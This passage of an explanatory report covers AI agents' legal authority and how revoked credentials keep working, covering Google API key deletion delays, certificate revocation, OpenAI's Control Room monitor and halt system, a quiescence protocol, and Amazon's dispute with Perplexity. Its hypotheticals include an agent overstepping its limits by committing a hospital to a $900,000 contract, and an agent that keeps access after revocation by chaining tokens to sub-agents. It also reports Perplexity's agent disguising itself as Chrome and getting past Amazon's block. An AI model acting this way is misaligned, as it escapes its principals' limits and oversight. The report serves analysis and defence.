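The type of claim also affects how much the customer could win. Suppose the goods normally cost £8,000, so the discounted price was £1,600. If she had a valid contract and had to buy the same goods elsewhere at full price, she could claim the £6,400 difference. A misrepresentation claim would cover only what she lost by believing the chatbot, which is probably nothing, since she got her deposit back.

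Small changes to the facts could change the answer:

| What happened | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The chatbot offers a new customer 10% off and the checkout accepts the code | The shop has to honour it, because the offer looks routine |
| A banner advertises a clearance sale and the chatbot confirms 80% off | The shop probably has to honour it, because the banner supports the customer's belief |
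| A notice beside the chat window states that only staff can agree discounts | The shop probably doesn't have to honour it, because the customer knew the limit |
| The owner notices the price and ships the goods anyway | The shop probably can't ask for more, because the owner accepted the deal |

Hinojosa thinks courts should generally hold businesses to what their chatbots promise, because a business chooses its chatbot and can test it, while a customer cannot tell which promises are authorised. She would give little weight to standard disclaimers, since they would defeat the trust the business invites by presenting the chatbot as its official service. But she accepts that this customer's conduct helps the shop's case.

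Mistake would be harder to prove if the customer had sent an AI agent to haggle for her. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made, after a technical fault, at about 250 times the market rate. The trading platform cancelled the trades. The court held that the platform had no right to do so, because the winning side's programmer had not known that such a mistake would occur. A court that followed this approach might ask what the customer knew when she set up her agent, and she might have expected only a modest discount.

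### Whether agency law fits AI agents

Legal scholars disagree about how much agency law can help. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to describe what can go wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are off limits, when the agent should check back, or whether it may pass work to others. Human agents raise the same problems, but Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

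Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to equate AI agents with human ones. They worry that calling software a legal agent could lead to legal personhood for software, which companies might then use to avoid responsibility. They would use agency law as a list of harms to prevent through engineering. For example, an AI agent can't buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order, so sellers can use their interfaces to restrict what agents do. They would also train AI agents to be loyal to their users. An agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 should not choose the more expensive one because the agent's developer has a deal with that seller.

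They criticise Kolt for concentrating on the principal and neglecting third parties. That would be a serious omission, since the people these chatbots misled were customers and other outsiders. But the two sides agree more on the main question than the criticism suggests, because Kolt also concludes that agency law's remedies have no simple equivalent for AI agents.

Hinojosa disagrees with both, arguing that apparent authority already covers chatbots and that courts can apply it without treating software as a person. This fits how customers experience a chatbot, but it would require courts to apply the doctrine to something the Restatement classes as an instrument. Courts haven't needed to do so yet, because they reach much the same result by treating the chatbot's words as the company's own.

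In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) are much less confident in technical controls than Desai and Riedl are. Current protocols can show that an AI agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it is using.

The 80% discount case partly supports both sides. The ordering system rejected the code, as Desai and Riedl would have hoped, which saved the shop from an automatic loss. But the chatbot had already made its promise in ordinary language, which no interface checked, and the owner still had to deal with a dispute.

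### Commitments beyond what the principal allowed

These rules can let an AI agent commit its principal to more than the agent's permissions suggest. Suppose the hospital's agent can pay up to $50,000 at a time, and its prompt forbids contracts longer than a month. It emails a supplier from the purchasing department's address and accepts a three-year contract at $25,000 a month. The contract totals $900,000, but every invoice is below the payment limit, and no permission in the hospital's systems restricts what the agent can promise.

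Most of an agent's authority ends if the hospital objects, but a valid contract still binds the hospital. The supplier can ask a court to enforce it, and switching the agent off doesn't cancel it. Apparent authority can even continue for a time after the principal withdraws the agent's actual authority.

Binding the hospital to a deal would still be a clumsy way for an agent to gain power, since the agent gains only if the deal itself serves its purpose. Extraordinary promises are also the least likely to bind the hospital, because a reasonable supplier would doubt them. Routine commitments are more likely to hold, particularly if the hospital has honoured similar ones before.

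A supplier that doubts an agent's $900,000 offer can phone the head of purchasing on a number it already has, or ask for a signed contract, before it commits. The agent's own assurance isn't enough, because apparent authority has to come from the principal. A counterparty can also refuse to deal with the agent at all, as Amazon has tried to do with Perplexity's shopping agent.

The hospital can make such checks easier by telling its suppliers what the agent may agree to. A supplier that has read "no contracts above $50,000 without a signature from the finance director" can't reasonably rely on an email in which the agent agrees to a $900,000 contract. Signed credentials like those in payment protocols could carry the same information automatically. But as Blycha and colleagues point out, a valid credential doesn't prove that the person who issued it had the right to. They propose registering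 each AI agent to an identified person or company, so that a counterparty would at least know whom to hold responsible.

Checking an agent's authority takes time, so suppliers will probably do it for large contracts but not for a $400 box of gloves. An AI agent that places small unauthorized orders could therefore commit its principal many times before anyone asks for proof of its authority.

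## How quickly revoked credentials stop working

A hospital that finds its purchasing agent placing orders it shouldn't can withdraw the agent's access, but the orders may not stop immediately. The revocation window is the time between withdrawing a credential and the last moment a system accepts it. This window can last from a few seconds to more than a week, depending on the credential, and is only part of the total delay.

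### The parts of the delay

Suppose the agent places one unwanted $400 order a minute. To stop it, someone has to notice the orders, and managers have to decide to cut the agent off, which is harder if the wards depend on it. An administrator then has to find the right credential and revoke it, and the revocation has to reach every system that checks that credential. Even after that, orders already in a queue may still go through.

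| Stage | Time | Cost of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the problem | 6 hours | $144,000 |
| Managers decide to cut the agent off | 40 minutes | $16,000 |
| An administrator revokes the credential | 5 minutes | $2,000 |
| The revocation reaches every system | 15 minutes | $6,000 |
| The queue of earlier orders empties | 1 hour | $24,000 |

In this made-up case, a revocation that spread instantly would save $6,000 of the $192,000, while noticing the problem in half the time would save $72,000. The proportions would differ if the thief expected to lose the stolen credential soon and did as much as possible in the last 15 minutes.

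The earlier model of delegated authority assumed that detection ends an agent's authority at once. If *k* more actions go through after detection, the expected number of completed actions rises from (1 − *q*)/*q* to

(1 − *q*)/*q* + *k*

With a 2% risk of detection per action, ten extra actions raise the total number of actions from 49 to 59. With a 20% risk, they raise it from 4 to 14, or from $200,000 to $700,000 at $50,000 per action. A hospital that is good at spotting misuse therefore loses much of the benefit if it is slow to act on what it finds.

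### Checking each time or trusting a token until it expires

When an agent presents a credential, the receiving system can check with a central server whether the credential is still valid. A revocation then takes effect at the next request. But every request has to wait for the check, and an agent that makes 5,000 requests a day generates 5,000 checks.

The alternative is a signed token with an expiry time. The receiving system checks the signature and the expiry time without contacting another system. With one-hour tokens, the agent contacts the login service only 24 times a day. But the login service can revoke access only by refusing the next renewal, so the current token keeps working for up to an hour, or 30 minutes on average if the revocation comes at a random moment. Five-minute tokens cut the average to two and a half minutes but require 288 renewals a day.

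Many large services keep a central record of valid credentials but copy it to servers around the world, or let each server save the result of a credential check and reuse it for a while. Engineers call such a system eventually consistent, because the servers will all agree in the end but some have old data in the meantime. Old data does little harm in a product description, but if it concerns which keys are valid, some servers will accept a deleted key after others have started to refuse it.

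Designers also have to decide what happens when a revocation check gets no answer. If the system refuses the request (failing closed), a fault in the central server stops everyone's work. If it allows the request (failing open), an attacker can keep using a revoked credential by blocking the check.

### Deleted Google keys that still worked

*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, May 2026) reports how long one very common credential keeps working after it is deleted. The security company Aikido ran ten trials over two days. In each trial, the researchers created a Google API key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

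The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. The success rate was erratic during that time. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

At four requests a second, a thief could make 3,840 attempts in 16 minutes. Leon's team ran five further trials with requests from three regions. The median success rate over the whole window was around 49% from the eastern United States and western Europe, and 22% from Singapore. At those rates, about 840 to 1,900 of the thief's attempts would succeed.

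A low success rate provides little protection because a thief can keep trying. If each request has a 5% chance of reaching a server that still accepts the key, a thief sending four requests a second will succeed once every five seconds on average. Leon points out that 23 minutes may not be the worst case, because the researchers limited their request rate out of consideration for Google's systems and a thief has no reason to do so.

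If the key's owner has enabled Google's Gemini models, a thief could copy uploaded files and saved conversations before the deleted key stops working. The owner would have trouble detecting this. Google's console removes a deleted key from view and displays a message that it no longer works. It also groups rejected requests made with any deleted key under a single label, so an investigator can't easily tell a thief from an old program that still uses a different deleted key.

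Google's size does not make the delay unavoidable. In less detailed tests, Leon's team found that deletion took effect in about one minute for a newer type of Gemini key and about five seconds for a service account key. The researcher Eduard Agavriloae had earlier measured a delay of about four seconds for access keys at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Changes to an account's permissions can also take time to take effect. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that someone may still be able to use a role for a while after losing it.

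| Change | Time to take full effect |
|---|---|
| Delete an AWS access key | About 4 seconds |
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| Delete a newer Gemini key | About 1 minute |
| Edit a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Delete a standard Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes |
| Change a Google Cloud group's membership | Several minutes, potentially hours |

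Removing someone from a group generally takes longer than adding them, according to Google Cloud. So if the hospital gives its agent access by adding it to a "purchasing" group, the agent may lose that access more slowly than it gained it.

Agavriloae showed that an AWS key could be used to create new credentials in the four seconds after it was deleted. A thief who does this has a credential that the owner doesn't know about and that still works after the deleted key stops working. A short revocation window is therefore safe only if the deleted credential can't be used to create others.

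Google at first closed Aikido's report without planning a fix, apparently because it considered the delay a known property of the system. On 22 May it reopened the report as a highest-priority bug, but it does not appear to have announced a fix since. Leon recommends assuming that deleting such a key takes 30 minutes and watching for successful requests during that time.

### Certificates and the browsers that check them

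Revocation is harder for website certificates because the authority that issues a certificate has no direct contact with the browsers that rely on it. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) describes the methods the industry has tried.

The oldest way to check whether a certificate has been revoked is the certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of all the certificates an authority has revoked. A browser that downloads the list can look up the certificate it has received. However, the lists are long and go out of date. One from the authority Let's Encrypt listed 1,562 certificates and was due for replacement after nine days, so a browser with a saved copy could have kept accepting a revoked certificate for over a week. Browsers generally didn't download these lists when connecting to a website because it took too long.

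The next method was to ask about one certificate at a time. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the serial number to the authority, which returns a signed answer. This had several problems:

- The browser had to wait. Mozilla's *CRLite* puts the median delay at 100 milliseconds per connection.
- The authority learned which websites people visited, as could anyone watching the connection, since the questions usually travelled unencrypted.
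- The answers weren't necessarily current. APNIC shows one that was valid for seven days.
- Let's Encrypt alone had to answer about 340 billion questions a month.

The worst problem was that most software failed open, meaning it accepted a certificate when the authority didn't answer. An attacker using a stolen certificate already has to be between the user and the real website, and can often block the browser's query to the authority as well. The browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Failing closed, or rejecting the certificate when no answer came, would have prevented this, but a fault at one authority could then have made millions of websites unreachable. Chrome stopped making these checks in 2012, and authorities no longer have to support them.

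Some websites send a recent OCSP response with their certificate, which removes the delay of requesting one and protects the user's privacy. But an attacker impersonating the site can omit the response unless the certificate requires one.

Firefox now uses lists again, in a compressed form called CRLite. Mozilla collects the revocations for all certificates in the public Certificate Transparency logs and encodes them as a pair of filters. The first filter flags every revoked certificate but also some valid ones. Because the logs show which certificates exist, Mozilla can find those mistakes in advance and build a second filter that corrects them. Firefox stores both and can check a certificate without contacting anyone.

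Mozilla says this takes about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day, while the roughly 3,000 full lists total 300 megabytes. Firefox updates its data every 12 hours, so a revocation can take that long to reach a user, plus the time the authority and Mozilla need to publish it. This is slower than with a Google key but faster than with a nine-day list.

Most people don't benefit, because they use Chrome. Google sends Chrome a daily selection of revocations. By Mozilla's count, it covers about 35,000 of some four million, or roughly 1%. Mozilla competes with Chrome, but an independent article published by APNIC reports even fewer entries in Google's list. Google tries to include the important ones, but Mozilla says about half of all revocations come without a reason, so nobody can reliably tell which ones matter.

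### Shorter certificate lifetimes

If revocation works badly, certificate authorities can issue certificates that expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in 2025 to reduce the maximum lifetime, then 398 days, in stages. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, is reducing the lifetime of its certificates from 90 days to 45.

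A fraudulently obtained certificate that nobody notices can therefore cause trouble for at most 47 days instead of 398. The shorter limit helps less when someone notices the theft. According to an APNIC article, attackers now work in minutes or hours, so 45 days is hardly better than 90. The article describes revocation as "same-week service in a nanosecond world".

Shorter certificate lifetimes also don't automatically limit the damage from a stolen website private key. Certificates are public, so a thief who has the key can download each renewed certificate and keep impersonating the site. The lifetime limits the damage only if the owner changes the key at renewal or stops renewing.

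In 2011 Adam Langley, then working on Chrome, proposed certificates that last only a few days, with no revocation. An owner who wanted to withdraw one would let it expire. This replaces a check on every connection with frequent renewals, as short-lived login tokens do, and the issuing authority could be offline for several hours without affecting anyone. But a certificate could still work for days after its owner decided to withdraw it, and credentials for an AI agent that can empty an account in an hour need to expire much sooner.

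### Credentials that nobody revokes

Fast revocation helps only if someone starts it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracks secrets, such as passwords and API keys, that programmers have accidentally published on GitHub. Of the working secrets it detected in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The share still working was 66% for secrets detected in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

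Judging by these percentages, owners who replace a leaked secret seem to do so mostly early. If the four groups were a single group measured at different ages, 23% of the secrets would stop working within roughly the first year, and 83% of the rest (64 divided by 77) would still work three years later. This inference is rough because programmers may have handled leaks differently in 2022 than in 2025.

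GitGuardian sells tools that detect secrets, so it gains from making the problem look serious. Truffle Security, which has the same interest, published *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). Its researchers searched an August 2025 snapshot of 224 million public code projects and tested the credentials in July 2026. They found 543,699 that still worked, including one from 2009. The working credentials had been public for a median of 784 days.

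That median doesn't measure the typical life of a leaked credential, because the search counted only credentials that still worked when tested. A key revoked after ten minutes would not appear in the results. The snapshot was almost a year old when the tests began, so no credential in the results could be much younger than that. The total also includes some keys that do little harm in public. For example, a Google key for displaying maps is meant to appear in web pages, but it has the same format as a key that can run up charges on a Gemini account.

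GitGuardian attributes the inaction to fear of outages. A company often doesn't know which of its programs use a key, so revoking it could break something. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys for much the same reason.

Automatic warnings don't solve this. GitHub tells many providers when one of their keys appears in public code, but Truffle Security notes that the scheme doesn't require them to revoke it. *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes a standard under which a leaked credential would have stopped working, or be close to it, within 60 seconds of someone finding it. This would remove most of the time spent deciding whether to revoke, but would cause some sudden outages. It would also require faster systems, since a standard Google API key would miss the deadline even if its owner deleted it the moment it leaked.

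AI tools are adding to the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian reports that code changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code leak secrets at about twice the usual rate, though the people who approve those changes share the responsibility. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. Of the secrets that worked, Google API keys were the most common.

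### Why an AI agent can outlast its credential

Deleting a key stops new requests made with it, but an AI agent may already have started work that doesn't need the key. The hospital's agent could have queued an order with a supplier, scheduled a payment for Friday or asked a sub-agent to compare prices overnight. The supplier's system checked the agent's authority when it accepted the order and may not check again before the order ships.

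Sub-agents with their own tokens can keep access after the original agent loses it. Suppose an agent can give a sub-agent a fresh one-hour token, and the hospital cuts off the agent's renewals at noon. At 12:59, a minute before its own token expires, the agent issues one to a sub-agent, which does the same for another just before 2 p.m. A chain of four tokens can last until almost 4 p.m., and if the chain's length isn't limited, access can continue indefinitely. Giving every token the same expiry time as the one it came from prevents this. Macaroons can do this because a sub-agent can't remove their restrictions.

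A command to stop may also have no effect. Under MCP and A2A, a protocol that agents use to delegate tasks to each other, cancelling a task is only a request. The other side can confirm receipt while the task continues.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

One way around this is to stop the model as well as revoke its credentials. In November 2026, OpenAI described an internal system that does this for its research jobs, such as training runs and tests of new models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

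*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room pauses an AI model's job. Other AI models monitor the model's reasoning and actions. If they detect a problem, they can raise an alert, or pause the job themselves by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The 35-second delay occurs because servers save the previous result of this check. OpenAI is trying to shorten and eventually eliminate the delay.

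Control Room fails closed, meaning that jobs stop if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. Most browsers did the opposite with certificates. Failing closed is easier to accept here because an interrupted training run costs OpenAI money but doesn't cut off the public's access to its services. Control Room covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI has separate arrangements for shutting down models in its public services.

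The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI and covers only part of the delay. It starts with the decision to stop, so it excludes the time it takes to notice a problem. It ends when the model can produce no more output, although a program the model has already launched could keep running. Some kinds of damage also take less than 35 seconds, as when Railway's system deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

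Limiting what a model can reach matters as much as being able to stop it quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, combines monitoring with sandboxes, which are restricted environments that limit what a model can affect during research.

### Proving that a grant has no effects left

When an AI agent's activity extends beyond one company's computers, nobody can stop all of it with a single action. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026), who both work at a company called Accentrust, ask what an organisation would need to know before it could safely say that a withdrawn grant can no longer cause anything to happen. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the original grant.

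Their first counterexample is easy to adapt to the hospital. The surgery and radiology departments have each authorised the same ordering agent on a supplier's platform. Under surgery's grant, the agent reserves some implants and queues a message to complete the order. The hospital then withdraws surgery's grant, receives accurate confirmation that the task has been cancelled, revokes the token and correctly observes that its own program has closed. The queue still delivers the message, and the platform turns the reservation into an order.

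Shutting down the agent would stop the order, but it would also stop radiology's work, which is still authorised. If the agent keeps running, it might continue surgery's leftover tasks using the permissions radiology granted.

Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording which grants each task needs. Suppose *A* is surgery's grant and *B* is radiology's. If either is enough for a task, the record lists two sets, {*A*} and {*B*}. If a task needs both, it lists one set, {*A*, *B*}. When the hospital withdraws *A*, the system crosses out every set that contains it. The first task can continue only after a fresh check and an explicit switch to *B*. The second task has to stop because it has no sets left.

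The full procedure works like this:

1. A central ledger retires the grant. From then on, nobody can use it to issue new credentials or delegate more work. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and of messages still on their way between them.
2. The system finds every task, credential, timer and message that relies on the retired grant.
3. Each service that can carry out an action installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later request under that grant. For every action it accepted before the fence went up, it issues a receipt.
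4. The services match each message sent against exactly one outcome, such as acceptance or rejection.
5. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts. The grant is quiescent, it is not quiescent, or the evidence is insufficient to tell.

Step 4 is necessary because two accurate reports can together miss an order that is in transit. One service may report an empty outbox just before it sends the order, and another may report an empty inbox just before the order arrives.

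The three verdicts also prevent the common mistake of treating a missing reply as success. If a service doesn't reply, the verdict stays at "insufficient evidence", however long the hospital waits.

### How well the procedure has held up

Zhu and Wang prove that a verdict of quiescence is correct if certain conditions hold, including that the list of services is complete, every fence works, and nobody can forge a signature.

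They also built a version that runs on one computer and tried it on 17 prepared cases. In the most informative cases, a separate program had already scheduled an action when the order to stop arrived. The program confirmed the cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Cancelled the task and retired the grant | 1 | Accepted |
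| Cancelled the task, retired the grant and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected both times |

The fence also worked in one case where the system restarted and in another where an old copy of the program had missed the change. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records.

These results show that the software works as designed, including that the fence rejects late actions, but not that it would work in a hospital. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, and no real supplier, bank or cloud provider took part. The more useful finding is that a scheduled action went through despite both a confirmed cancellation and a retired grant.

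The procedure doesn't undo actions already taken. If the supplier accepted the implant order before the credential was blocked, the hospital gets a receipt for the order but still has to deal with it. The procedure also has no guaranteed completion time, because one unreachable service can delay the final result indefinitely.

The cooperation of other companies is probably the hardest condition to meet. Zhu and Wang show that if a service offers no way to list or block its pending work, evidence from elsewhere can't establish whether the grant is finished. Many suppliers' systems are probably like this today. The hospital can fence its own payment system, which would stop money from leaving, but it can't fence a supplier's warehouse. To stop an order already there, someone would have to contact the supplier and ask.

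## Withdrawing authority in law and in organisations

Disabling an AI agent's credential changes what computers accept, but it doesn't inform the people who have been dealing with the agent, and they may keep acting on its messages. The law often protects them if they do. Under section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), ending a legal agent's actual authority "does not by itself end any apparent authority". Apparent authority lasts until the person dealing with the agent can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

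### An order after the dismissal

Suppose the hospital withdraws its purchasing agent's authority on Monday, and an administrator closes the agent's account in the purchasing system. Nobody stops the program or closes the mailbox it uses to write to suppliers. Nobody tells the glove supplier, which has filled the agent's weekly orders for two years and been paid every time. On Tuesday the agent emails an order for $6,000 of gloves, and the supplier accepts it.

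If the buyer were a person, her actual authority would have ended on Monday, when the hospital told her she was dismissed. The supplier believed she had authority because two years of her orders had been paid, and nothing about Tuesday's order contradicted that belief, so the hospital would owe the $6,000. The hospital might recover its loss from her, since she knew about her dismissal when she placed the order.

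The hospital would probably have to pay for an AI agent's order too, since courts tend to treat the agent as the hospital's instrument and the hospital had not disclosed the dismissal. But it would have no dismissed buyer to recover the money from.

The answer would change if the supplier had read a notice on Monday evening saying that the agent could no longer place orders. It might also change if the agent had ordered forty laptops for delivery to a private address, because a reasonable glove supplier would have phoned to check the order.

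Under section 2.05, someone who did nothing to create a false belief can still be liable for it if she knew that others might act on it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. A hospital that learns on Wednesday that its old agent is still emailing suppliers should therefore tell them straight away.

It makes sense to notify the largest suppliers first. Suppose the leftover orders would come to $10,000 a day, and five of the hospital's 60 suppliers receive 80% of its spending. Phoning those five would reduce the daily exposure to about $2,000 before anyone has written to the other 55. The hospital needs a list of everyone the agent dealt with, and the purchasing system's records will be incomplete if the agent also did business by email.

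The party that grants a power can't always withdraw it. A hospital that borrows against its scanners may give the lender the power to sell them if the hospital stops paying. Under sections 3.12 and 3.13, the hospital generally can't revoke this power on its own, because the power exists to protect the lender. If the lender used an AI agent to run the sale, the hospital would normally have to pay off the debt to stop the sale.

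### When several parties gave permission

If an agent needs permission from several parties, any of them can stop it by refusing. When permission from one party is enough, the agent keeps its authority until every party withdraws. Section 3.16 of the Restatement allows several people to appoint one legal agent together, but its text doesn't specify whether one of them can dismiss the agent alone. They would be wise to settle this when they make the appointment.

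The same issue arises when an agent works inside an online account, because both the account holder and the website have some control over access. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, discusses *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power Ventures ran a service that used people's Facebook accounts with their consent. The court held that the company also needed Facebook's permission, so the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. Amazon relied on this decision when it tried to keep an AI shopping agent out of its store.

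### Amazon's demand to stop

The agent is part of Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) gives Amazon's account of how the dispute began. Amazon's lawyer wrote the letter in preparation for suing.

According to the letter, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. When Amazon objected, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent working inside customers' own accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to make the agent identify itself, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

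In the letter, dated 31 October 2025, Amazon demanded that Comet's agent identify itself and that Perplexity respect its decisions about agents in Amazon's store. It gave Perplexity until 3 November to confirm that it would comply. Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

### The injunction that never took effect

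On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She followed *Power Ventures* in concluding that the user's permission was probably not enough.

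Judge Chesney's order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's password-protected pages and required the company to destroy the customer data it had collected there. Perplexity had asked the court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, based on Perplexity's market valuation. Chesney refused because the order affected only one use of one product.

The judge gave Perplexity a week to seek help from the Ninth Circuit, which paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Because of the pauses, the injunction never took effect, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's Really at the Keyboard*, although Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes it as having kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts.

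### Who enters Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that Comet's agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". "Whoever" therefore excludes the software but can still include Perplexity, because the definition they cited covers companies.

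Perplexity's position depended on how the agent works:

1. A user asks the agent to find a product on Amazon.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the browser on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. Her browser carries them out by sending requests to Amazon.

Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the judges concluded that it is the user who enters Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. They also applied the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They warned that, on Amazon's reading, people could face criminal liability for using an AI browser to shop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since much of it concerned the possibility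 that the agent wouldn't choose the best price or product.

The result therefore depends on where the software runs. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, the user could give the same instruction and get the same paper towels, but Perplexity might then be the one accessing Amazon's computers. Wu points out that AI companies are already moving towards running agents on their own servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer.

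Wu would instead have courts ask whom the agent is acting for. They would presume that the company behind an agent shares the user's permission, unless the website showed that the company had used the session for its own purposes, such as a separate commercial project. The result would not depend on which servers the agent used. But a website can't see what the user asked for, so it would often have to sue before it could find out whether it had a case. Wu acknowledges this difficulty but thinks the website's own records and court-ordered disclosure would usually provide enough evidence.

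### What the court left undecided

The decision was narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss the CFAA requires. They left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could count as entering a website. They also didn't rule on claims in contract or tort (civil wrongs such as trespass).

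*Power Ventures* therefore still stands, and a company that does enter a website's computers may need the website owner's permission. Rijo's summary that no statute lets retailers bar such agents is too broad.

The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. Amazon's terms already allow it to close the accounts of people who direct AI agents in breach of its rules. Wu found no evidence in the court record that Amazon had closed any Comet user's account, perhaps because those users are also its customers.

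### What has happened since

Amazon asked for a rehearing before 11 judges. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's main argument, which concerned a user who asks only for paper towels. Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the pages, so in Amazon's view the user never decided to visit its site. This is a fair point about vague requests, but it doesn't help Amazon when the user names the store.

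On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court. On 21 September, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, and had accused Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If the accusation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it challenges the fact on which the August decision rested. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the new accusation.

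More than a year after Amazon first asked Perplexity to identify Comet's agent, Amazon had no court order in force against Perplexity. A user could have withdrawn her own permission at any time by no longer using the agent.

### A right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should control whether an account holder may use an AI agent. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. The proxy acts as her representative and doesn't take over the account, and she can revoke the delegation at any time. The right covers only how she uses her privileges, so the proxy can do nothing she couldn't do herself.

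One economic model covers three arrangements for agents' access to websites. Under platform control, a website can refuse any agent. Under user control, it must accept any agent that the user authorises. Under certified delegation, it must accept agents that meet a standard covering matters such as security, record-keeping and the user's ability to revoke access, but may refuse the rest.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a user and an agent company can spend $60 adapting an agent to one website, which would produce $100 of value. The agent would also cause $50 of harm to other people, for instance by exposing their data. Spending another $10 on safety work would reduce this harm to $5.

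| Who decides | What happens | Gain to user and agent company | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | It could demand half the value once the money is spent, so nobody builds the agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| User | They build the agent but skip the safety work | $40 | $50 | −$10 |
| User, if the agent is certified | They build the agent and do the safety work | $30 | $5 | $25 |

Economists call the problem in the first row "hold-up". The website's threat to refuse the agent becomes powerful only after the others have spent money they can't recover. In the second row, the user and the agent company skip the safety work because they would pay for it and other people would benefit.

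Certification does best in this example because of the numbers used. If the agent were worth only $65, nobody would pay $70 to build a certified one. Zhang and Xu don't claim that one arrangement is always best, and they describe their simulations as illustrations. Much would depend on who ran the certification, since a website that set the standard itself could make it impossible to meet. The certifier would also become another party able to withdraw an agent's access.

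Their proposal might not have protected Comet. The right doesn't cover agents that bypass security systems, and Amazon says Perplexity got around its block in a day. Wu would reply that the block wasn't a security barrier, because the user's password remained valid and the block was aimed at her choice of software.

### Agents without an owner

Withdrawing authority inside an organisation is legally simpler, but someone has to know that the agent exists. This is hard to discover if an employee has connected the agent to her own account, because the log shows only her name.

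An agent can also keep running after the employee who set it up has left. The personnel department normally tells the IT department to close her account, but if the agent has its own account, nothing prompts anyone to close it, because the agent has no leaving date. If the agent used her account, closing it stops the agent without warning, and a colleague who needs the agent's work may ask IT to reopen it.

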